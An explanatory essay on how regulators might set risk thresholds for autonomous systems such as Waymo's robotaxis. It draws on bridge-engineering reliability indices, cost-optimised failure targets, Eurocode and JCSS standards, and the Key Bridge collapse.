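# Setting safety thresholds for autonomous systems when the worst case is unknown and delay has a cost

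## What a risk threshold decides, and why autonomous systems are hard to judge

A risk threshold is a stated level of risk above which people may not use a system, or may use it only with further safety measures. Regulators have long set thresholds for nuclear plants and chemical works, and engineers have designed bridges to meet them. Autonomous systems now need them too. These are machines and software that act without a person directing each step, such as driverless cars, algorithms that read medical scans, and AI agents that carry out work on a computer. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable before such a system goes into use, and usually before anyone has seen all the ways it can fail.

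The authority can release the system, restrict it to part of what it might do, or withhold it. Driverless taxis produced an example of each within four months of 2026, all involving Waymo, the robotaxi company that Alphabet owns. The release came on 14 August, when the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the company's updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle. The restriction came on 11 November, when another state agency, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, while service on ordinary streets continued. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, three of the cars had entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway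 patrol units that were holding back traffic.

That same month, a council committee in Washington, D.C., voted down a bill that would have opened the way for driverless taxis by 2028, with a cap of 200 cars per company. The mayor-elect, Janeese Lewis George, voted against it. She said the technology was still in its test phase and the city "cannot be a guinea pig", according to FOX 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*.

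A committee of six could settle the matter for Washington, D.C., because Congress has passed no national safety law for autonomous vehicles. City councils and state legislatures therefore set their own terms, as Infobae's *Estados Unidos quiere regular los robotaxis* (2026) describes. In Minneapolis, the council voted 7–6 to require a paid human monitor in every driverless car. The mayor vetoed the measure on the grounds that it was effectively a ban, and FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* reports that the council then failed to override him.

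Safety was only part of these disputes. In *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs*, an opinion piece that favours the Washington bill, Ibrahim attributes the bill's defeat mainly to worry about drivers' livelihoods. A risk threshold cannot resolve that worry, but it can fix in advance what would count as safe enough, so that evidence could change the answer on safety.

### Two ways of getting it wrong

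An authority can release a system that turns out to be unsafe. It can also withhold one that would have prevented deaths and injuries.

Regulators can sometimes reverse a mistaken release, but only after the public has been exposed to the risk for a while. Cruise, once Waymo's rival in San Francisco, has lost its permits to carry the public and to test without a human operator, according to the California State Assembly. The DMV's freeway ban on Waymo was a partial reversal. Waymo says the construction-zone incursions on Route 101 that led to the ban involved no collisions or injuries, but the DMV objected that they had recurred after the company had corrected for similar ones in May.

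A mistaken decision to withhold a system is harder to see. *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026) describes how a team at Hunter College in New York published a finding in July 2026 that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's for-hire vehicles, then retracted it after the company pointed out serious flaws. The revised version found that Waymo's cars had 87% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. New York has not legalised driverless cars, so the Waymo miles must have come from other cities and the comparison is loose. Even so, an official relying on the first version would have had a documented reason to keep out a fleet that the same researchers judged much safer a few weeks later.

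Delaying a helpful system allows harm it would have prevented to continue. Waymo estimates from its own data that its cars, driving a little over 4 million miles a week, prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. The company is assessing its own product, and the estimate is only as reliable as its comparison with human drivers. Even if the estimate is exactly right, nobody can identify the people who avoided injury, while anyone can point to a visible failure like the one in the construction zone near Burlingame. An official who responds only to visible failures will therefore lean towards keeping the system off the road, even when doing so causes more harm overall.

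### Risk, severity, exposure and reference period

Harm, hazard and risk have fixed meanings in engineering. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with its severity. That probability depends partly on exposure, the extent to which people or property come within reach of the hazard. For example, a fault that occurs only on freeways poses no risk to a car that never uses them.

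Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, break that probability down for a vehicle. It depends on how often the source of the hazard appears, how much time the car spends where it could hurt someone, and the chance of averting the harm at the last moment. As an invented example, suppose a fleet spends a million hours a year close to pedestrians and misjudges a pedestrian's path once in every 10,000 of those hours. That makes 100 dangerous moments a year. If late braking or a quick step back onto the kerb averts 95 of them, five collisions remain. If one collision in five causes a serious injury, this hazard adds one serious-injury crash a year. An engineer or a regulator can lower that figure at any point in the chain. The California ban, for example, removed the cars from the place where their software was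 failing, without changing the software.

A probability also needs a reference period, the span of time over which it applies. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, cite the upper limit that Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, recommended for nuclear power, which was about one death a year for every 10,000 people. A person exposed to that risk for seventy years would have about a 1 in 140 chance of dying from it. Both figures describe the same hazard, so a threshold that omits the period could be read as either a yearly or a lifetime risk.

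A threshold for vehicles can also count crashes either per year or per mile. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company put more of them on the road, but that its crash rate per million miles is falling. As the fleet grew, a limit on crashes per year would have become harder to meet, while a limit on crashes per mile would have become easier.

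The ISO/IEC guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. Under that definition, a fleet that will eventually kill someone can still be safe. The guide notes that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, and it advises drafters to avoid the word where they can.

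Zero risk would be a poor target. Nolte and colleagues point out that driverless cars work in an open world, where developers cannot foresee every situation, and that a car cautious enough to rule out all harm would lose much of its usefulness as transport. A law that aimed for zero risk could keep the technology off the road altogether, and people would go on driving themselves and having crashes. British regulators reached a similar view for industrial hazards. EHS Today's *Agency Defines 'Unacceptable', 'Tolerable' and 'Negligible' Risks* quotes Bill Callaghan, then chair of the Health and Safety Commission, as saying that risks "cannot, and should not, be eliminated". *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes the resulting scheme, which has three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, those in the bottom region are broadly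 acceptable, and those in between are tolerable only if the operator has made them as low as reasonably practicable.

If tolerable risk depends on a society's values, engineers cannot work it out by studying the machine, as Khlaaf and Myers West argue forcefully. Following Starr, they distinguish risk tolerance, which is how much risk a society will withstand, from the risk threshold, which is the measured level above which someone must act. Starr holds that in a democracy the technologist's job is only to estimate the risk. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies have begun to set the tolerance as well, without any public decision about it.

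### Three difficulties that people often run together

Estimating the risk of an autonomous system is hard because of three separate problems, which are often all called "uncertainty" even though they need different remedies.

Safety engineers search for hazards systematically, working forwards from a faulty component or backwards from an accident, but according to the textbook chapter *Safety*, no such technique can guarantee a complete list. A collision on 8 May 2026 seems to be an example of a hazard that was missed. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and a Waymo car stopped when one of them signalled it to. According to the account of the recall filing in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the way ahead looked clear, and the car rolled forward into another vehicle. The Straits Times' *Waymo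 recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms the outline. The published accounts don't establish whether Waymo had anticipated this sequence, but it is the kind that is obvious only afterwards. The collision also shows a limit in the ISO/IEC guide, which describes "safe" as protection from *recognised* hazards, because a system can fully meet that description and still have a failure that no one has recognised.

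Other failures are on the list, but nobody can say how often to expect them. Nolte and colleagues include malicious attack among the sources of hazard for automated vehicles. Sam Schwartz, the former New York traffic commissioner who led the Hunter College team, has co-written a novel in which terrorists hijack driverless cars to kill thousands of people. Mileage helps to estimate how often ordinary crashes will happen, because each mile is something like a new trial of the car in traffic. It is little help in estimating how often attacks will happen, because an attacker chooses when to act and may wait until the fleet is large enough to be worth attacking. An *unknown worst case* is a severe failure that nobody has listed, or whose size or frequency nobody can bound from the evidence.

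Autonomous systems are also hard to judge when they change after approval. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while its red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company's filing with the federal road-safety agency, traces the fault to an update of 20 August. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused this problem before. The update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus, and the car drove past to clear the way. Any assessment made before the update would have found nothing wrong with this feature.

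In November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into 2,895 of the vehicles because most of the violations had occurred after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has improved the behaviour further and has received no citations since March. An *adaptive system* is one whose behaviour changes after release in this way, through software updates, learning or changes in its surroundings, so evidence about it goes out of date.

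More test miles would sharpen an estimate of how often a fleet hits pedestrians. They would do little to resolve the hijacking problem, and they would lose some of their value with the next update. The distinction also helps us avoid calling every bad surprise an unknown. When California closed its freeways to Waymo, driving into construction zones was already a known fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) had described it in July, and the company could count the incidents, but the correction had failed.

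### An example fleet

Suppose a city regulator must decide whether to allow a driverless fleet that would drive 100 million miles a year, roughly half of Waymo's annual total at 4 million miles a week. Human drivers covering the same distance would have about 21 crashes a year that kill or seriously injure someone.

The figure of 21 comes from Waymo's published benchmark for human drivers, which is 0.21 such crashes per million miles. Waymo averages the rate over the areas where its cars operate and adjusts it for the parts of each city where they drive most. The rate is 0.10 in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco, so the same fleet would be compared with 10 crashes a year in one city and 39 in the other. The benchmark excludes freeways and is not adjusted for crashes that weren't reported to the police. Waymo reports a rate far below the benchmark for its own cars, but in the example the regulator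 does not know the new fleet's true rate.

Suppose, for simplicity, that every mile the fleet drives replaces a mile that a person would have driven. If the fleet would have 5 serious crashes a year, each year of refusal leads to 16 crashes that could have been avoided. If it would have 30, each year of operation adds 9. The two fleets might look much alike when the decision is made. Either might also have a fault that the yearly average doesn't reflect, such as a bad update that makes hundreds of cars fail within the same hour and does more harm than a year of ordinary driving.

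A natural first step for the regulator is to borrow the reliability index, the single number bridge engineers use to express a design's margin of safety, and check whether it suits a system that keeps changing. The regulator then chooses a comparison and a number. For driverless cars, the standard is often a positive risk balance, meaning that they cause no more harm overall than the driving they replace. Next, the regulator tests whether the evidence shows that the fleet meets the standard, and allows for failures that nobody has listed. The regulator can only then estimate what is lost by waiting, weigh it against the risk of release, and let the fleet grow in stages with a fresh check after each change.

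## How bridge engineers set an acceptable probability of failure

Every bridge has some chance of collapsing, because engineers don't know its exact strength or the heaviest load it will carry. They therefore design to a target failure probability, which a design code sets for a stated period. *Structural reliability as applied to highway bridges* (Nowak and Szerszen, 2000) traces the method to the late 1960s. Cornell, one of its pioneers, proposed a reliability index in 1969, and code writers in North America and Europe have since built their bridge codes around it.

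### From strength and load to a probability

The calculation starts from a limit state, the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable performance. Collapse is an ultimate limit state, while a lesser fault such as excessive sagging is a serviceability limit state. For a single girder, let R be the load it can carry (its resistance) and Q the load it has to carry. The limit state is R − Q = 0, and the girder fails if R − Q drops below zero.

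Engineers treat a bridge's resistance and its load as random variables, each with a mean and a standard deviation. According to Nowak and Szerszen, resistance is uncertain because materials vary, builders don't hit the exact dimensions, and the engineer's analysis is approximate. The load includes the bridge's weight, which engineers can predict to within a few per cent, the weight of the traffic, and the extra force from vehicles bouncing on the deck. The standard deviation of that extra force is about 80% of its mean. The American code writers estimated the traffic load by extrapolating from truck surveys to the heaviest load they expected in 75 years.

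The reliability index, written β (beta), is the distance between the expected strength and the expected load, counted in standard deviations of their difference:

β = (mean R − mean Q) / √(var R + var Q)

Here var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If R and Q are independent and normally distributed, the failure probability is Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

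Suppose girders of a certain design can carry 200 tonnes on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The heaviest load on a girder over its lifetime averages 100 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 15. The means differ by 100, and the standard deviation of the difference between capacity and load is √(400 + 225) = 25. The index is therefore 100/25 = 4.0, and the failure probability is Φ(−4.0), or about 3 in 100,000 over the girder's lifetime.

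A simple safety factor compares only the girder's average strength with the average load, and here it is 2. The index β also depends on the spread. If the standard deviation of the load were 25 tonnes instead of 15, the safety factor would still be 2, but β would fall to 3.1 and the failure probability would rise nearly thirtyfold, to about 9 in 10,000.

The calculated failure probability also depends on the shape of the distributions far from their means, where engineers have the least data. Early calibrations used a logarithmic version of the formula, β = ln(mean R / mean Q) / √(V<sub>R</sub>² + V<sub>Q</sub>²), where V is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For the same girder it gives 3.8, or about 6 failures in 100,000, which is roughly double the earlier probability even though the means and standard deviations are the same. Since the 1990s engineers have used an iterative procedure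 that can handle other distributions, but they still have to choose the distributions.

### The factors a designer uses

Code writers calculate β in advance, so the designer of an ordinary bridge never calculates it. They turn the result into load factors, which scale the loads up, and resistance factors, which scale the strength down. The designer then checks one inequality: the sum of the factored loads must not exceed the factored resistance. Training slides from SHRP2, an American highway research programme, give it in essentially this form.

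European codes work in much the same way, except that the designer divides the strength by a factor. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) lists load factors of 1.35 for permanent load and 1.5 for variable load. For a concrete column that has to carry 60 tonnes of permanent load and 40 tonnes of variable load, the designer multiplies each load by its factor and adds the results to get 141 tonnes. The strength factor for concrete in compression is 1.5, so the column must have a nominal strength of about 212 tonnes, based on a concrete strength that only 5% of samples would fall below.

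Such simple rules cannot give every structure the same reliability. Köhler and colleagues analysed 810 design cases with different materials and loads. Under one of the three formulas countries may choose from, the average reliability index over 50 years was 3.74, close to the target of 3.8. Individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, or failure probabilities from about 8 in 1,000 down to 3 in a million. Using separate factors for wind, snow and the weight of people and furniture would have roughly halved the scatter. The researchers warn that the absolute values depend on their modelling assumptions. They know of no reports of higher failure rates in the two decades or so countries have used these formulas.

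### Calibrating the target to bridges already in service

A code writer still needs a target, and one way to get one is to calculate the index for bridges that people already consider satisfactory and aim for a similar value in new ones. The American bridge code that AASHTO, the association of state highway officials, published in 1994 got its target this way.

According to Nowak and Szerszen, the code writers selected about 200 bridges from different regions of the United States, favouring current and expected designs over very old ones. They gathered statistics on loads and materials, built probability models from them, and chose a procedure for calculating the reliability index, β. They then calculated β for bridges that met the old code, used the results to choose a target, and adjusted the load and resistance factors until new designs came close to that target.

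Nowak and Kaszyńska report in *Target Reliability for New, Existing and Historical Structures* that the reliability index under the old rules varied from about 1.9 to 4.4, depending on the span, material and girder spacing. Under the new code, it varies only from about 3.7 to 4.5.

The target reliability index is 3.5. AASHTO (2010) equates this with a failure probability of 2 in 10,000 over a design life of 75 years, or 2.7 in a million a year. That figure applies to a single girder in a bridge with several. When one girder begins to give way, its load gradually shifts to its neighbours, so the bridge as a whole is much safer than any one of its members, according to Aspire, a magazine for bridge engineers. Nowak and Szerszen put the index for the whole system about 2 points higher. If two girders each have an index of 3.5 and fail independently, the chance of losing both is 2 in 10,000 multiplied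 by itself, or an index of about 5.3. If the same weakness affects both, the second girder adds no safety and the index stays at 3.5.

Nowak and Kaszyńska defend calibration on practical grounds, because the data for working out an ideal target are hard to get. They argue that if a class of structures has had no reported problems, its code is adequate and perhaps conservative, and they suggest that code writers can then use the lowest calculated index as the target. That rule would give a target of about 1.9 from their own figures for the old code, far below the 3.5 that was chosen, so whoever chose the target must also have judged which bridges were good enough.

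Köhler (2020) points out another advantage of calibration in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*. Design formulas contain "hidden safety", cautious assumptions that engineers added over many years and never measured, so the calculated failure probability of a bridge is not its real one. But the comparison between old and new designs still holds if the same bias affects both.

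The drawback is that nobody learns the absolute level of safety. Köhler goes further and argues that a failure probability is a property of the analysis and its assumptions, not of the bridge, and that an engineer should apply a target only to cases similar to those that produced it. The figure of 3.5 is a good guide for an engineer who uses similar models on a similar bridge, because the record of those bridges supports it. That record does not justify using 3.5 for another kind of machine, even if the formula is the same.

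### Minimising total cost

The other way to set a target is to weigh the cost of extra strength against the losses it prevents. In Köhler's *Target Reliability II*, the best design has the lowest sum of construction cost, which rises with strength, and expected loss from failure, which falls as strength rises. The expected loss is the probability of failure multiplied by the loss if the structure fails.

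Suppose the girder in the earlier example belongs to a bridge whose failure would cost $100 million, and that each extra 10 tonnes of average strength costs $5,000. The standard deviations stay the same. The last column of the table shows how much each additional 10 tonnes reduces the expected loss.

| Average strength (tonnes) | β | Lifetime failure probability | Expected loss avoided by the last 10 tonnes |
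|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 3.2 | 6.9 in 10,000 | $187,000 |
| 190 | 3.6 | 1.6 in 10,000 | $52,800 |
| 200 | 4.0 | 3.2 in 100,000 | $12,700 |
| 210 | 4.4 | 5.4 in 1,000,000 | $2,600 |
| 220 | 4.8 | 0.8 in 1,000,000 | $460 |

Raising the strength from 190 to 200 tonnes costs $5,000 and avoids an expected loss of $12,700. Raising it to 210 tonnes costs another $5,000 but avoids only $2,600, so the engineer stops at 200 tonnes, which gives a target index of 4.0. The engineer would go on to 210 tonnes, and an index of 4.4, if failure cost ten times as much or if each 10 tonnes of strength cost $1,000 instead of $5,000.

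Köhler's full version works with yearly probabilities and includes two further quantities: the interest rate γ, and the rate ω at which structures become obsolete. At the optimum, approximately,

C<sub>I</sub>(γ + ω) / (C<sub>0</sub> + H) = −dP<sub>f</sub>/dp

where p is the design parameter, such as the thickness of a beam, and C<sub>I</sub> is the cost of one more unit of it. C<sub>0</sub> is the fixed cost of construction, H is the further loss if the structure fails, and the right-hand side is the reduction in yearly failure probability that one more unit buys. A structure that will soon be replaced has a high ω and justifies less spending on strength, because there are fewer years in which the strength could pay off.

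The best-known targets based on this reasoning are in *Target Reliability*, a chapter in the model code of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group of specialists. The committee calls these values tentative, and they apply to ultimate limit states over one year.

| Relative cost of making the structure safer | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
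|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | 3.3 (5 in 10,000) | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
| Normal | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (5 in 1,000,000) |
| Small | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (5 in 1,000,000) | 4.7 (1 in 1,000,000) |

The committee classifies structures by the ratio of total cost (construction plus failure) to construction cost. Consequences are minor if the ratio is below about 2, as for silos and farm buildings, moderate between 2 and 5, as for offices and flats, and large between 5 and 10, as for major bridges and hospitals. The most common design situation is in the middle of the table, with a target index of 4.2. The committee advises a higher target for a part that would break suddenly, because people would have no warning or time to get clear.

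Cost affects these targets more than consequences do. The accepted failure probability falls by a factor of 100 from the top to the bottom of any column, but by a factor of only 10 or 20 from left to right across any row.

### Eurocode targets and their reference periods

The Eurocodes, the common European design standards, set reliability targets for two reference periods. *Target Reliability Levels in Present Standards* (Holický, Marková and Sýkora, 2014) lists these targets with examples.

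| Consequences of failure | Examples | β for 1 year | β for 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Farm buildings | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Medium | Homes and offices | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| High | Grandstands, public buildings | 5.2 | 4.3 |

The two columns express the same level of safety. An index of 4.7 means a yearly failure probability of about 1.3 in a million. Over 50 years that adds up to about 6.5 in 100,000, which corresponds to an index of 3.8.

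This conversion works only if failures in different years are independent, but a bridge keeps the same beams from one year to the next. In *Annual reliability requirements for bridges and viaducts*, de Vries, Steenbergen and Maljaars (2023) modelled a concrete bridge whose own weight makes up 70% of the load. When they designed it to meet the 50-year target of 3.8, its reliability index in the first year was only 4.3, which means its failure probability was more than six times what the one-year target allows. The risk fell in later years, because a bridge that survives its early traffic is probably not one of the weak ones. For a steel bridge subject to fatigue, the risk rose over time because damage builds up with use. De Vries and colleagues therefore recommend checking the risk in each year, since a bridge with a low probability of failure early on may have an unacceptable one later.

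The American target of 3.5 covers 75 years, while the Joint Committee's 4.2 covers one. AASHTO gives the yearly equivalent of 3.5 as 4.6, so the American target is the stricter of the two.

The Eurocode targets have a weaker basis than their precision suggests. Köhler found no documentation of how the code writers arrived at 4.7, and he considers it high compared with what either cost optimisation or life safety would require. One annex treats the values as minimums for every structure, while another treats them as averages to aim for across many structures, which is a much looser requirement. Vrouwenvelder, in *Target reliabilities in codes of practice*, observes that most national codes don't explicitly count the cost of safety measures. Such costs may still influence the targets indirectly, for example when a code accepts lower reliability in existing structures than in new ones.

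### What society will pay to save a life

In *Optimal and acceptable reliabilities for structural design*, Fischer, Barnardo-Viljoen and colleagues (2019) criticise the Joint Committee's targets because they are chosen to minimise financial loss, which does not guarantee an acceptable level of life safety.

Engineers can deal with this by adding a second test. They estimate society's willingness to pay for measures that save one additional life, and they keep strengthening the structure as long as the next improvement saves lives for less than that. In Köhler's notation, a design is acceptable if

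−dP<sub>f</sub>/dp ≤ C<sub>I</sub>(γ<sub>S</sub> + ω) / (SWTP × N<sub>F</sub>)

where SWTP is the willingness to pay, N<sub>F</sub> is the number of deaths expected if the structure fails, and γ<sub>S</sub> is an interest rate chosen for society as a whole.

For example, the collapse of a footbridge with the same strengths and loads as the girder in the table might cost only $5 million in repairs and disruption but kill 50 people. Every figure in the table's last column would be a twentieth as large, so on financial grounds the engineer would stop at 180 tonnes and an index of 3.2. However, the next 10 tonnes would cost about $190,000 per life saved, and the 10 after that about $785,000. Going from 200 to 210 tonnes would cost $3.8 million per life saved, which exceeds the American figure that Köhler gives as $2.5 million to $3.2 million, depending on the interest rate. The life-safety test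 therefore requires 200 tonnes and an index of 4.0.

These sums come from an index that relates a country's spending on safety to what its economy can afford, and Köhler stresses that they do not put a price on any particular person. They vary enormously between countries, and the figure for Mali is about $50,000. If materials cost the same in both countries, the test would require much less strength in Mali for an identical bridge with the same number of people on it.

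The international standard ISO 2394 expresses the life-safety test as minimum one-year indices. Holický and colleagues, working from its final draft, list minimums of 3.1, 3.7 and 4.2 where the relative cost of saving a life is high, medium and low, respectively. Four of the nine targets in the Joint Committee's table are below 4.2, so the minimum can override them when an inexpensive improvement would protect many lives.

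For existing structures, Dutch engineers cap any one person's risk of death at 1 in 100,000 a year and derive the minimum reliability index from that cap. For the most serious class of consequences, de Vries and colleagues report a minimum index of 4.0 over one year. The cap protects people even when improving their safety would be expensive, while the willingness-to-pay test can leave them exposed.

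### Reading the target correctly

The Joint Committee set its target of 1 in 100,000 a year partly by counting what safety costs, so proposing it as a general standard for dangerous technology would mistake it for a pure safety requirement. If extra strength had been more expensive, the target for the same building with the same occupants would have been 5 in 10,000. The committee also expects a lower reliability target for most existing structures, because strengthening a finished building is harder than adding steel to a design. Nowak and Kaszyńska would lower the reliability index for existing structures by one point.

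Great uncertainty also lowers the target reliability. When the standard deviation of the load or the resistance exceeds about 40% of its mean, as it often does for earthquakes and accidents, JCSS recommends a lower reliability class, because "the additional costs to achieve a high reliability are prohibitive". In the girder example, if the standard deviation of the load rose from 15 tonnes to 50, keeping the index at 4.0 would take an average strength of about 315 tonnes instead of 200. At the original prices, and with a loss of $100 million, the cheapest design overall would then have an index of about 3.8, which more than doubles the accepted failure probability. This reasoning applies to a spread that engineers have been able to estimate, not to a load that nobody has thought of.

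The targets also leave out failures due to human error or ignorance. They apply to a structure as designed, not as built, and depend on separate checks of the design and construction to catch gross mistakes. Köhler shows why this omission need not distort the choice of strength. Suppose every bridge had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a mistake that would make it collapse however strong its girders were. Going from 200 to 210 tonnes would still avoid about $2,600 of expected loss, so the engineer would still stop at 200. But the total probability of failure would be more than thirty times the calculated one.

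A target of 1 in 100,000 is therefore a sound basis for sizing a beam, but it is a poor forecast of how often bridges collapse, especially since collapses often have causes that the calculation leaves out. Köhler's argument also depends on human error being equally dangerous however strong the bridge is. If stronger girders would sometimes prevent a badly designed bridge from collapsing, leaving out human error makes the chosen strength too low.

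The table stops at a cost ratio of 10. Above that, if the loss is also large in absolute terms, JCSS classes the consequences as extreme and recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which may show that the structure should not be built. Optimising the strength cannot show this, because the calculation assumes that society wants the structure. JCSS based its targets on the assumption that, for almost all engineering facilities, the only reasonable response to failure is to repair or rebuild. A full analysis has to determine whether the structure's benefits justify the risk of losing it, including any losses that rebuilding could not reverse.

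## Checking whether the bridge method fits a system that changes

A reliability index holds only for the loads that went into it. The girder in the earlier example could carry 200 tonnes on average, and its heaviest lifetime load averaged 100 tonnes, which gave an index of 4.0. Suppose heavier trucks come into use and the average load rises to 130 tonnes, while the standard deviations stay at 20 and 15. The index becomes

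β = (200 − 130) / √(400 + 225) = 70/25 = 2.8

The 30% rise in load has raised the failure probability about eightyfold, from 3 in 100,000 to 260 in 100,000. The girder has not changed, so an inspector who examined it would find nothing wrong. The owner could restore the index to 4.0 by raising the average strength to 230 tonnes or by keeping the heaviest trucks off the bridge, but would first have to notice that the traffic had changed.

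### The five assumptions

To calculate an index, engineers need measurements of the load and a physical theory of how the structure fails. They also assume that they have listed every important way it can fail, that conditions will stay much the same, and that one cause will not bring down every structure at once. The regulator in the fleet example has to check whether these assumptions are true of driverless cars before using the method.

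The assumption about measured loads partly holds. For a driverless car, the load is the traffic it meets. A company can count how often its cars meet jaywalkers, ambulances and roadworks. These counts are useful while the cars stay within the same operating domain, meaning the roads, weather, tasks and other conditions the authority has approved them for, but they transfer poorly to other places. Human drivers have nearly four times as many serious crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so measurements from one city could mislead a regulator in the other. Traffic can also react to the cars, whereas a truck's weight doesn't depend on the bridge it crosses. Pedestrians who learn that driverless cars always brake for them may step out more often.

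The assumption that a physical theory of failure exists holds for a car's brakes and steering, but not for software that has learned from examples how to interpret traffic. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, explain that confidence in ordinary safety-critical software comes largely from understanding how it works in every circumstance, which engineers can seldom achieve for learned behaviour. With a physical theory, engineers can calculate what 130 tonnes will do to a girder they have tested only at 100. Nobody can calculate in the same way how a vision system that works in drizzle will perform in a snowstorm.

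No list of failure modes is certain to be complete, even for a bridge, but learned software makes the problem much worse. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby write that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have "huge numbers of individually rare defects". Driving software could have the same problem. Suppose the example fleet's software has 10,000 separate faults, each appearing once in 10 billion miles. At 100 million miles a year, the fleet would encounter any particular fault about once a century, so testers would probably miss it. But it would encounter some fault about 100 times a year, and fixing the latest one would make no noticeable difference, so the assumption that the failure modes can be listed fails for the fleet.

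Conditions around a bridge usually change slowly enough for its owner to recheck it every few years, but a company can change the behaviour of a whole fleet overnight, as Waymo did with the update that led to its school-bus recall. In the girder example, only the load changed. An update changes the car's equivalent of the girder's strength, and the traffic may be changing too. Many updates make the cars safer, but they still violate the assumption that conditions are stable.

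The last assumption also fails. A bad update can put the same fault into every car on the same day, which engineers call a common-cause failure, whereas an overloaded truck can break only the bridge it is on. Bridges can share a weakness if their designers all followed a design code that overlooked something, but each bridge would still need its own overload before it fell.

An index of 3.5 or 4.0 for a driverless fleet would therefore have no clear meaning. Even without a formula for the strength of a car's software, the regulator can still borrow the practice of stating a target and its reference period in advance, and can compare the cost of extra safety with the harm it prevents.

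### Bridges had unknown worst cases too

A defender of the bridge method can reply that bridges have also failed in ways their designers hadn't considered, and that engineers kept the method and improved it. The best-known example is the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, which opened in July 1940 and fell that November in a wind of only about 40 miles an hour. Its designers had treated wind as a steady sideways push and left a generous margin, so the bridge could have resisted a much harder push. But the deck was so shallow and flexible that air flowing past set it twisting, and each twist drew more energy from the wind until the deck broke up.

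Engineers tested models in wind tunnels before building a replacement with a deeper, stiffer deck. The new bridge opened in 1950, after a delay partly due to the war. Wind-tunnel tests became a normal part of designing long suspension bridges.

The Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore failed because ships had become too large for it to withstand a collision. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025) explains that the 1969 code its designers followed didn't mention ship collisions. The builders added some protection anyway, including fenders around the main piers and four large barriers in the water. Early in the bridge's life, a 390-foot container ship lost its steering and hit one of the main piers, wrecking the fender but doing only minor damage to the pier.

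On 26 March 2024 the *Dali*, a 984-foot ship about ten times as heavy, lost power, missed the barriers and hit the same pier. Much of the bridge fell into the river, and six road workers died.

Inspectors found the Key Bridge in satisfactory condition in 2021 and again in 2023. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, later defended the bridge's owner by saying that it had passed every federal safety assessment for 30 years, according to FreightWaves' *NTSB faults Maryland in Key Bridge collapse*. That may well be true, but the inspections checked the condition of the bridge and its fenders, and the risk rises as ships get bigger even if that condition stays the same.

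A different calculation would have revealed the risk. For each pier and each class of ship, engineers estimate

yearly frequency of collapse = N × PA × PG × PC × PF

where N is the number of ships passing in a year, PA is the probability that a ship goes off course, and PG is the probability that an off-course ship hits the pier. PC is the probability that the collision brings the bridge down, and PF is an adjustment for anything that shields the pier. Adding up the results gives the figure for the whole bridge. Busier traffic raises N, while larger ships raise PC.

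The investigators put the Key Bridge's annual probability of collapse at 0.0029, or about one collapse in 340 years. The code's limit for critical bridges is 0.0001, or one in 10,000 years, so the risk was almost 30 times the limit. With 3,775 large ships passing in 2023, the chance of collapse was about 1 in 1.3 million per passage. Meeting the limit would have required a chance of about 1 in 38 million.

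The investigators made this calculation after the collapse, and a single collapse cannot confirm a rate of one in 340 years. But they used a published method and data on recent ship traffic. The NTSB concludes that if the owner had done the same calculation, it would have known the bridge exceeded the limit.

The target for a girder under ordinary traffic is about 2.7 failures in a million a year. Even the limit for critical bridges allows about 37 times that probability, and the limit for typical bridges is ten times higher still. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because losing one girder need not bring down a bridge, but cost explains much of the difference. *Safer bridges through performance-based design* (2024), an article by the engineering consultancy Exponent, notes that making a bridge withstand a head-on collision with a modern ship may be impractical. A regulator who wanted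 to hold driverless cars to "the bridge standard" would first have to choose which of these figures to use.

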